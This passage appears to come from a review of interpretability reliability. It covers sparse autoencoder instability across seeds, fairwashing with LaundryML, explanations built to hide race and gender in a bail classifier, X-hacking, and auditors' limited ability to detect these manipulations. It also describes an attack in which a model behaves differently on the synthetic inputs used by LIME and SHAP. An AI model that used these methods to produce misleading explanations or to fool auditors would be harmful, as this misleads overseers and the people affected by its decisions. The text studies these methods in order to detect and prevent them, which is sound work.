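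When seeds change the network itself, differing explanations may each be right for their own model, as with the gene lists from Bensmail's regressions, whereas two SAEs of one network describe the same activations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks with near-best accuracy, but these disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, they also generally agreed least about which inputs mattered most.

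### Attempts to make the result stable

Fixing the seed makes an SAE repeatable but no less arbitrary, as with random tie-breaking in trees. Changing the training objective can make the learned features depend less on the seed. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a ridge-style penalty on the SAE's weights. In SAEs for Pythia 70M, this raised the fraction of live features strictly shared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

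Most of this gain may come from shrinking the dictionary. At $k = 40$, about 1,700 of 16,384 latents survived the penalty, and 35% of these is about 600 shared features. There were up to 330 before, so the number less than doubled if the original share was close to 2%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

They also report that steering worked more often with the penalty. Steering tests a feature's explanation by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, then checking whether the text changes as the explanation predicts. Among features with a valid explanation, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, every sampled feature had a valid explanation without the penalty, while 115 of 300 had none when the penalty was used. If those 115 count as failures, the success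 rate with the penalty is 8.0%, a much smaller improvement.

The baseline is also oddly low. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of features had a decoder similarity above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable on the same model and layer. The wider dictionary may explain part of this gap. Training length may explain more, since the stable share in Lim and colleagues' runs was far lower after 50 million tokens than after a billion.

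Another approach restricts the directions an SAE can learn. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Fel and colleagues (2025) reduced instability by anchoring dictionary directions to archetypes taken from the data. This limits how far two runs can diverge, but it can also rule out correct features. Suppose a feature $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$, so the activations are either $f_1$ or $f_1 + f_2$. If every dictionary direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, it has the form $f_1 + b f_2$ with $b$ between 0 and 1. The SAE then can't learn $f_2$ as a separate direction and has to learn a blend.

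Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most frequently recurring ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained more stable features. The drawback is having to train several SAEs first. Lim and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting stability from a single run. Their best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectations, features in crowded regions recurred more often.

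The choice of sparsity rule can make a larger difference than any of these additions. In the GPT-2 experiment, SAEs with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents had almost no unstable features, and 81% of their features were stable. But they explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. JumpReLU had a better trade-off than TopK, with 4% of its features unstable at 90% of variance explained, compared with 12% for TopK.

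### Does agreement between seeds show that a feature is real?

A feature that recurs in 95 other runs does not depend on the starting weights, but it may still depend on what all the runs share, including the data, the dictionary size and the sparsity rule. For example, gradient descent from small random starts returns about (1, 1) on every run, even though the network ignores $x_1$.

The same can happen in an SAE. When the limit on active latents, $k$, is too low, the dictionary with the lowest error blends features, so runs that train well should learn the same blend. Dictionaries from different seeds also tend to overlap more when fewer latents are active. An analyst who chose $k$ by seed agreement alone would therefore tend to choose low values, where blending is most likely.

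Theory gives no stronger guarantee. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data end up with the same features if they share an objective, both samples represent the same population, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. This shows only that the SAEs match each other. These conditions can all hold when the unique best dictionary is a blend, and both SAEs will then learn that blend.

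There is some evidence that agreement across seeds reflects more than the training procedure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs the same way on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the share of stable features collapsed. The procedure alone would have kept that share high, so stable features must reflect some structure that GPT-2 acquired in training. Scores for automatic explanations were a less reliable sign of learned structure, since features of the untrained model could still score highly. The control doesn't show that each stable feature is a unit the network uses, because a blend of two learned features would also disappear when the network is untrained.

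Fewer features recur when a shared setting changes than when only the seed changes. Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size with different numbers of active latents, $k$. When $k$ rose from 32 to 128, 76.0% of features in the smallest SAE still had a match, compared with 91.8% for a new seed. For the SAE with 4,096 latents, the figures were 72.0% and 87.0%. So at least 15% of the features in each of these SAEs recurred under a new seed but not with the larger $k$, and many of them probably depend on the sparsity limit.

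Features that stay the same under both changes could still be wrong if the different settings favor the same kind of explanation. In the running example, ridge regression, the elastic net and gradient descent from zero all return (1, 1), so more runs of these procedures would add agreement without showing that (1, 1) is right.

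## Surrogates fitted to contain or omit chosen features

A penalty can depend on anything a program can compute about a surrogate, including which features it contains and how it treats different groups of people. Someone who wants a network to look harmless can therefore add a penalty to the fitting objective that favors harmless-looking surrogates, just as other analysts add a penalty for size. The surrogate may still imitate the network well, and readers cannot detect the extra term from its fidelity score.

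In the running example, the network computes $2x_2$ and the data always have $x_1 = x_2$. Suppose $x_2$ is a feature that a company isn't supposed to use. Its analyst adds a small charge $\mu$ for any surrogate that mentions $x_2$:

$$(2 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \mu\,[w_2 \neq 0]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For any positive $\mu$, the only minimum is (2, 0), which has perfect fidelity but uses only the input that the network ignores. Ridge regression picked (1, 1) from the same line of tied surrogates by penalizing the size of the weights, while this penalty picks (2, 0) based on which inputs the surrogate uses.

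### A charge for unfairness

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave the name "fairwashing" to promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagined a company whose model has made decisions about a group of people, who then complain and ask for an explanation. Their algorithm, LaundryML, fits rule lists to the model's decisions about these people. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, tried in order until one applies, with a default answer if none does.

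They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the rate of positive decisions,

$$\big|\,P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0)\,\big|,$$

where $\hat y$ is the decision and $s$ marks the group, such as men or women. LaundryML then minimizes

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

The error is the share of complainants for whom the list and the model give different predictions, and $K$ is the number of rules. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives an ordinary surrogate with a length penalty. Suppose one list has an error of 2% and an unfairness of 0.13, and another of the same length has an error of 9% and an unfairness of 0.058. The second list has the lower objective value once $\beta$ exceeds 0.49.

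LaundryML finds rule lists in order, starting with the best. It builds on CORELS, an exact search for rule lists that works much as GOSDT does for trees. Once it has the best list, it repeats the search several times, each time withholding one of that list's conditions. The best of the new lists ranks second, and the process continues from there. Aïvodji and colleagues collected 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

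| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | income above $50,000 | gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | reoffending within two years | race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The models in the table are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On Adult Income, the method also found suitable lists for a neural network. An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence put gender second in the Adult Income model and last in the surrogate. On the recidivism data, race ranked fifth in the model and thirteenth in the surrogate.

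These surrogates differ from (2, 0) because their unfairness depends only on their decisions. A list that agreed with the model about every complainant would be exactly as unfair as the model, so a fairer list has to disagree with the model about some of them. If the smaller group makes up a share $q$ of the people, lowering the difference by $\Delta$ requires disagreement about at least a share $q\Delta$ of all the people. With a smaller group of one third, going from 0.13 to 0.058 requires disagreement about only 2.4%, so a more flexible surrogate could hide this much unfairness at a fidelity of nearly 98%. The recidivism result is much less convincing, because the list disagrees with the model about one person in four.

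Aïvodji and colleagues also fitted lists for individual complaints, using only the people most similar to the complainant. For each of the 2,634 rejected women they considered in the Adult Income data, the strongest fairness setting produced a list that had zero unfairness and agreed with the model's decision about her. Even a list that rejects everybody meets both conditions, because it treats the groups equally and matches the one decision that counts towards fidelity.

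### Three explanations of one bail classifier

Leaving out a feature can reduce fidelity far less than changing decisions does, and it can strongly affect readers. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this with law students and a classifier that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or commit another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students which of 37 features a bail classifier should use and which it should leave out. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It was 83.3% accurate on held-out data.

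To explain the classifier, they modified MUSE, which fits nested if-then rules by optimizing a sum of several weighted terms for fidelity and readability. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a prohibited feature and added to that sum a reward for each desired feature that appeared anywhere in the explanation. Using different lists of prohibited and desired features, they produced three explanations of the same classifier.

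The researchers showed each of 41 students either the classifier or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and asked whether the student would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Prior jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
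| Explanation with all four features | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the expected features | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity was almost the same for all three explanations, so it can hardly explain the differences in trust. The students' written reasons also focused on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, even though the instructions said that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

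The groups were very small. The first three percentages fit one of 11 students, one of ten and seven of ten. That leaves ten students for the last group, but 88% is not a possible share of ten, so perhaps two gave no usable answer and seven of the other eight trusted the model. Either way, one or two students could account for the difference between 70% and 88%. The evidence that leaving out race and gender increased trust is much stronger, since only two of the 21 students who saw those features trusted the model.

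The classifier was also a set of rules, not a neural network. Lakkaraju and Bastani needed one that students could read so that they could measure trust in the classifier itself. But rules can imitate other rules unusually well, and a neural network may be harder to match at 98%. The study is therefore better evidence about how readers react to such explanations than about how easily someone could produce them for a network.

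The remaining six students used an interactive version of MUSE that let them request different explanations, such as one showing how the classifier treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. If the true rate of trust were still 70%, a result this low would occur about 1% of the time, so the interaction probably helped. Interaction only works, though, if the company lets readers ask about the features it would prefer to hide.

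### When a surrogate can leave a feature out

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Their proof uses two inputs that are always equal, as in the running example.

Their second theorem covers features that are not exact copies. Call a model acceptable if it includes the desired features and leaves out the prohibited ones, and let $L$ be the share of inputs on which two models disagree. The theorem uses five models:

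- $B$ is the classifier.
- $B_+$ is the acceptable classifier closest to $B$.
- $E$ is the best surrogate of $B$.
- $E'$ is the best surrogate of $B_+$.
- $E_+$ is the best acceptable surrogate of $B_+$.

Two quantities measure the cost of the restriction:

$$\varepsilon_R = L(B_+, B), \qquad \varepsilon_A = L(E_+, B_+) - L(E', B_+)$$

The first is how much the classifier's answers must change if it can't use the prohibited features. The second is the extra error from requiring the surrogate to be acceptable too. (The published definition of $\varepsilon_A$ has its two terms the wrong way round.) Two models can't disagree more often than the sum of their disagreements with a third, so

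$$\begin{aligned} L(E_+, B) &\le L(E_+, B_+) + \varepsilon_R \\ &= L(E', B_+) + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_R \\ &\le L(E, B_+) + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_R \\ &\le L(E, B) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A. \end{aligned}$$

For instance, if the best surrogate disagrees with the classifier on 2% of inputs, $\varepsilon_R$ is 1% and $\varepsilon_A$ is 0.5%, an acceptable surrogate exists with at least 95.5% fidelity. That surrogate will mislead readers who would accept that fidelity and who judge a model by which features they see.

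The most important term is $\varepsilon_R$, which is small when the other features carry enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones, as postcodes often do for race. If they carry none, leaving a feature out makes the surrogate much less accurate. Suppose changing a defendant's race would change the answer for 20% of defendants, the data contain two equally large racial groups, and no other feature predicts race. Any surrogate without race then gives the wrong answer for at least 10% of defendants.

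But $\varepsilon_R$ is also small when the prohibited feature rarely changes the classifier's answer. In the bail study, fidelity was only 0.7 points lower for the explanation with just the expected features than for the one with all four. Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute such results to reconstruction, but a classifier in which race has little effect could give the same fidelity. The explanation would hide race's effect in both cases, but the hidden effect would be much larger in the case of reconstruction.

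### How much fidelity a fairer surrogate gives up

The first LaundryML experiments did not show how general the problem was. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) replaced the penalty on unfairness with a limit. For each of 300 limits, they looked for the surrogate with the lowest error among those whose unfairness stayed below the limit. They used four kinds of model, including deep neural networks, and four definitions of unfairness.

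The surrogates in the table are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a yes/no decision. Each is at most half as unfair as the model it explains. The unfairness column uses the same definition as LaundryML. The fidelity column holds for every definition of unfairness and every model reported.

| Dataset | Deep network's unfairness | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|
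| Adult Income | 0.16 | above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | 0.09 | above 96% |
| COMPAS (repeat offending) | 0.28 | above 81% |
| Default Credit | 0.03 | above 90% |

Fidelity was lowest on COMPAS, where the network was most unfair. This is expected from the earlier arithmetic, because with two groups of equal size, halving a difference of 0.28 requires the surrogate to disagree with the network about at least 7% of people. On Default Credit, the network had hardly any unfairness for a surrogate to hide.

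In most cases, limiting unfairness reduced the surrogate's fidelity only slightly. A simple surrogate already gets some decisions wrong, so the limit may mainly change which people those errors affect. Many of the fairer surrogates would therefore belong to the Rashomon set at a modest tolerance.

Aïvodji and colleagues then tested two ways an auditor might notice the manipulation. When they checked the surrogate on people who weren't among the original complainants, its fidelity and unfairness stayed much the same. The second test was to check the surrogate after the company updates its model. In one case on Adult Income, a surrogate fitted to a deep network had a fidelity of 95% to that network and 93% to 95% to three other kinds of model. This is unsurprising, since accurate models trained on the same data usually agree about most people. An auditor therefore can't rely on a drop in fidelity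 to reveal fairwashing.

They suggest measuring the opportunity for fairwashing instead, by finding the lowest unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If the fairest of these is about as unfair as the model, a company can't use that class of surrogate to fairwash it. The range of unfairness among these surrogates was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS. An auditor can use this measurement to learn how much room the company had to fairwash, but not whether it did.

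### X-hacking

A company that controls the model can also search for a different model with a convenient explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report one with a statistically significant result. X-hacking selects among retrained models, but the same search would work just as well over surrogates of one fixed network, with candidates judged by their fidelity to the network instead of their accuracy.

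They used automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many kinds of model and settings, on 23 datasets. The baseline was a random forest with default settings. The aim was to find a model at least as accurate in which the baseline's most important feature, ranked by SHAP values, was no longer among the top three. They compared two strategies:

- **Cherry-picking** runs ordinary AutoML for an hour and looks through the results. On about a third of the datasets, no more accurate model met the aim. On a similar share, nearly all of them did.
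- **Directed search** puts the explanation into the objective, rewarding accuracy and low importance for the chosen feature together. It found a suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, and on 14 of them in under six minutes.

In a longer test with the top four features of every dataset, neither directed search nor random sampling found an acceptable model for 20 of the 92 features. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. In simulations, they could shift importance between features that carried the same information, but not away from a feature whose information appeared nowhere else. This is close to the condition in the bail theorem. They add that if all features are independent, importance cannot shift without a change in accuracy. That seems too strong, because two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes and may then use different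 features.

Sharma and colleagues propose that a reviewer run a similar search and plot how the explanation varies across models. A reported value at the far end of this distribution would be suspicious, although an honest analyst could also get such a value. Sharma and colleagues found no evidence of X-hacking in real use, but they say that current tools make it easy.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, tried to measure this opportunity directly. For each feature, they took the share of near-optimal models that rank it among their $k$ most important. Their score is

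$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_{\text{features}}\,(\text{share}).$$

On 28 datasets, the AutoML package AutoGluon had scores close to zero at small tolerances, while another package, H2O, had markedly higher scores. The paper concludes that H2O's users are more exposed to X-hacking.

The score can miss disagreement about the feature an analyst would most want to hide. If every model ranks income in its top three, the score for $k = 3$ is zero, even if race is in the top three for half the models and far down the list for the rest. An analyst could still choose whether race appears. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between packages, because Woźnica and colleagues used one importance measure for all AutoGluon models but two for H2O models, with a separate one for neural networks. Some of the disagreement within H2O could come from using different measures.

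### Whether an auditor can detect the selection

An auditor checking for unfair decisions may not need to examine the surrogate, because anyone with the model's decisions for both groups can compute the difference directly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible when predictions are public, provided the auditor relies on explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

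If the auditor has only query access, the company might change the model's answers during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies an auditor who also has labelled data to compare the answers with. It derives how much unfairness a company could still hide, and stresses that the auditor must keep this data private.

Another test compares the surrogate's fidelity between groups. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe this earlier proposal in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* and note that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference, so a moderate difference proves little. The test also can't detect a surrogate that only leaves out a feature. In the running example, (2, 0) agrees with the network for every group in the data, so the test finds no difference.

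*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced AXE, which tests the features an explanation names. For each case, AXE uses only the explanation's top features to find the most similar cases in the data, then predicts the model's output from its outputs on those similar cases. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested AXE against an attack by Slack and colleagues. The attacked model uses race or gender on real data but a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so both methods report the harmless feature. For all ten such models, across three datasets, AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones. For one COMPAS model, the explanation naming race scored 0.99 and the one naming the harmless feature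 scored 0.74. Two older measures, which change a feature's value and record how the output changes, were less reliable; one failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven.

Rawal and colleagues describe this as a 100% success rate, but the test was easy for AXE because the models decided by a single protected feature and the harmless features predicted the output much less well. With copied columns, AXE would give (2, 0) and (0, 2) the same score, since $x_1$ predicts the network's output exactly as well as $x_2$. More generally, the better the other features reconstruct a prohibited one, the less well AXE distinguishes them from it, and the less fidelity a surrogate loses by omitting it.

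A query with $x_1 \neq x_2$ would distinguish these two surrogates, but AXE uses only real data because the attack exploits artificial inputs. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to trust the model's answers to unusual queries. These answers will expose the manipulation if the company has manipulated only the surrogate, but they may be false if it has also built the model to recognise such queries.

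Hinns and colleagues studied cherry-picking in counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have led to a different decision. They define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the best available one under the provider's own criterion. In their example, a woman is refused a loan, and the provider's criterion is to change as few features as possible. The best explanation then changes her income and gender. To avoid mentioning gender, the provider reports one that changes income, employment and age, and afterwards claims to have minimized the distance between her application and the changed one. The reported explanation is the best by that measure, at 1.025 compared with 1.044. A provider would do the equivalent with a surrogate by choosing the penalty after seeing which features each penalty leaves in.

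They found that an auditor's ability to detect cherry-picking was extremely limited in practice, even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary variation between reasonable settings often changed the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did. They recommend reproducible procedures, common standards and limits on the provider's choices rather than looking for signs of manipulation afterwards. Sharma and colleagues suggest registering the analysis plan in advance. Such rules prevent a provider from changing the criterion later, but they don't ensure that the criterion is good. A company could announce beforehand that its surrogates will never mention race, follow that rule, and still report (2, 0).

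## How analysts choose among results by plausibility

An analyst can unintentionally report a misleading surrogate by adjusting the fit until the result looks right. Readers cannot detect this choice from the fitting objective or, if the surrogates are equally faithful, from the fidelity score.

### Choices made after fitting

Analysts decide which penalties, sizes and seeds to try, when to stop, and which run to keep. Many surrogates are too large to show whole, so analysts also pick what readers will see, such as ten features of a LIME explanation or a few latents from a dictionary of 32,768. Finally, a person or a language model names the parts, for example by summarizing some of the inputs on which an SAE latent fires as "starts with S".

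In the running example, the network computes $2x_2$ and the data always have $x_1 = x_2$. Suppose an analyst wrongly expects the network to rely on $x_1$. Ten settings from earlier sections, with penalties too weak to affect fidelity noticeably, give these surrogates:

| Surrogate | Settings that return it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| about (1, 1) | ridge; ridge with $x_1$ recorded 1.1 times as large; elastic net; gradient descent from (0, 0) | 4 |
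| (0, 2) | lasso adjusting $w_2$ first; lasso with $x_1$ recorded 0.9 times as large; gradient descent from (−1, 1) | 3 |
| (2, 0) | lasso adjusting $w_1$ first; gradient descent from (1, −1) | 2 |
| (3, −1) | gradient descent from (2, −2) | 1 |

The analyst first tries ridge, the elastic net and gradient descent from zero, which all return about (1, 1). The analyst correctly reasons that these methods spread weight over copied inputs, and tries the lasso next. It happens to adjust $w_2$ first and returns (0, 2). This is correct but looks wrong to the analyst, who reorders the columns, gets (2, 0) and stops. The analyst then reports a lasso surrogate with perfect fidelity that uses only $x_1$. This describes the surrogate accurately, but the network uses only $x_2$.

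Two of the ten settings return (2, 0), so the analyst would eventually have found it whatever order they tried the settings in. Reporting the most common result, (1, 1), would not have helped, because it is also wrong.

For other networks, the expected story might appear under more settings or under none. Suppose it is false, but each of ten equally faithful settings shows it independently with a probability of 0.2. An analyst who stops at the first expected result then reports the false story with probability

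$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

An analyst who commits to one setting in advance reports it only 20% of the time. Even three attempts raise the figure to 49%.

In practice, settings are not independent. Two similar penalty strengths usually give almost the same surrogate, so ten settings may give far fewer than ten separate chances. If they form five pairs that always agree, the probability falls to 67%, and if all ten always agree, it is 20%. But it can rise above 89% if the analyst deliberately tries dissimilar settings, since these cover more of the Rashomon set.

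### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (faithfulness). They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction about reoffending. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation than as a property of the explanation.

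Useful explanations can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

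They conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not use people's ratings of explanations, users' performance, or human-provided labels. Such labels reflect what a model should do, but an explanation has to cover wrong predictions too.

Fidelity can be measured without human judgement, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using it to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They attribute this assumption to researchers without endorsing it. Copied columns violate it, and so do the two perfect XOR trees, one of which tests a feature that the network ignores. Other tests have their own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies whose results can vary between tasks and models.

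### How practitioners settle disagreements

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They looked mainly at the top five to ten features, and most counted it as a disagreement when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

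To see how people choose, the researchers ran a second study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations. The two explanations in each pair were for the same prediction by a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Whenever they saw any disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on, if either, and why.

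| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| One method is better because of its theory or publication date | 33% |
| One explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% |

Only the second reason is strictly selection by plausibility. One participant rejected an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". The other two reasons are preferences for a method, which people can apply without looking at the explanation. These preferences make selection more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option and Gradient × Input in 7.0%.

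The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary heuristics or don't know how to resolve disagreements. It comes from only the 14 people who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five named no way of deciding, and two suggested measures such as fidelity. The experiment also differs from choosing among tied surrogates. Han and colleagues wrote all six methods as linear fits with different neighbourhoods and losses, so some of the disagreements arose because the methods answer different questions. In those cases, the participants could have asked which question they wanted answered.

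### How data scientists read the output

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied what data scientists notice once they have an explanation. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a dataset on income, a trained model and one of two tools. One tool, SHAP, explained a set of boosted decision trees. The other displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and can be read directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the task.

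Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In one problem, two columns recorded the same information about education, which can divide the importance between them, as in the running example. Only three people noticed. In another problem, the researchers had set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four people noticed, and one participant who missed it said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

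A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether readers would notice incorrect charts. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Compared with participants who saw the correct charts, this group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicion, and about as willing to deploy the model. Few participants in either group understood the charts. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant, and 1.9% could do so for the other two types of chart.

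More experienced participants were more sceptical. Experience correlated negatively with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the models (−0.27). Kaur and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they are small and come from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Experience therefore seems to help a little.

Plausibility also looks like a natural test to applied researchers who misread an explanation of a model as evidence about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% read the output this way, for example as evidence of what makes customers leave. Someone who does this will naturally check the explanation against what they know about customers. But a model can rely on a feature that has no effect on customers, and an accurate explanation of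 the model would then look wrong.

### Evidence from lay readers

Several recent studies look at language models that explain answers in words. These studies are less directly relevant to how analysts choose among surrogates, because the explanation is text and the reader usually isn't an analyst.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 ratings from people recruited online. Participants read an argument by GPT-4o for an answer to a common-sense question, against it or both, then rated the answer's plausibility on a five-point scale. Compared with ratings made without arguments in an earlier study, supporting arguments raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on another. They lowered the average rating of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44 respectively, possibly because arguing for something obvious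 makes it seem doubtful. The results show that fluent text can make a false claim more believable, but participants did not rate whether the text described GPT-4o's reasoning.

In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that such explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful, and that plausibility depends on the reader's expertise. A layperson may find medical jargon convincing where a doctor would see a mistake. Interpretability researchers might therefore be harder to persuade than the people in Palta and colleagues' experiment. But their expertise in methods may not help them recognize which of two neat interpretations of a neuron is true.

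### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a case where experts' interpretations failed. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each as one neuron's activation. They interpreted a neuron by looking for a theme in the sentences that activated it most, which is also how researchers usually name SAE latents.

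For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events. Those from novels showed people handling objects such as a document from a briefcase, a business card and a walkie-talkie. An analyst who used only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing account of the neuron, but the three accounts have almost nothing in common.

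The researchers then tested how common this was. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences ranked highest for a neuron, ranked highest for a random direction in BERT's activations, or were chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
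| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Across the four collections in the study, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. A single reader's impression is also weak evidence of a pattern. Counting each annotator separately, people saw a pattern in about a third of the sets that had none by design (last row).

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main explanations besides annotator error. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activations, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The top ten sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a common theme. These patterns are real, but they depend on the collection as much as on the neuron, because another collection has different sentences farthest along the same direction.

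A more varied dataset reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word, using a dataset drawn from many sources. For each neuron checked, the top examples came from at least two sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly in only one kind of text.

### Controls with random networks

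Another check is to run the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the proposed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper collects similar results from AI, where researchers have found convincing feature rankings, SAE features and circuits in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

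The control has four steps:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a score $T$, such as the accuracy of the explanation's predictions.
2. Replace the trained weights with random ones, keeping the architecture.
3. Run the same method on the random network and record its score, and repeat this for $B$ random networks.
4. Compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

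If three of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks can bring $\hat p$ below 0.05, but only if all of them score lower than the trained network.

The paper applied this to probes, simple models that predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly weighted versions. The probes' success alone therefore doesn't show that BERT represents sentiment. Probes probably work on the random versions because even random weights give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with praise. In a second test, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions.

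The result depends on what the control randomizes. In an experiment on the locations of places, researchers kept the trained vectors for individual words in the language model Pythia 160M and randomized only the layers after them. A probe predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 from those vectors alone, and still about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained final layers did better than the random ones, so the model adds some information about location, but most of what a probe finds there was already in the word vectors.

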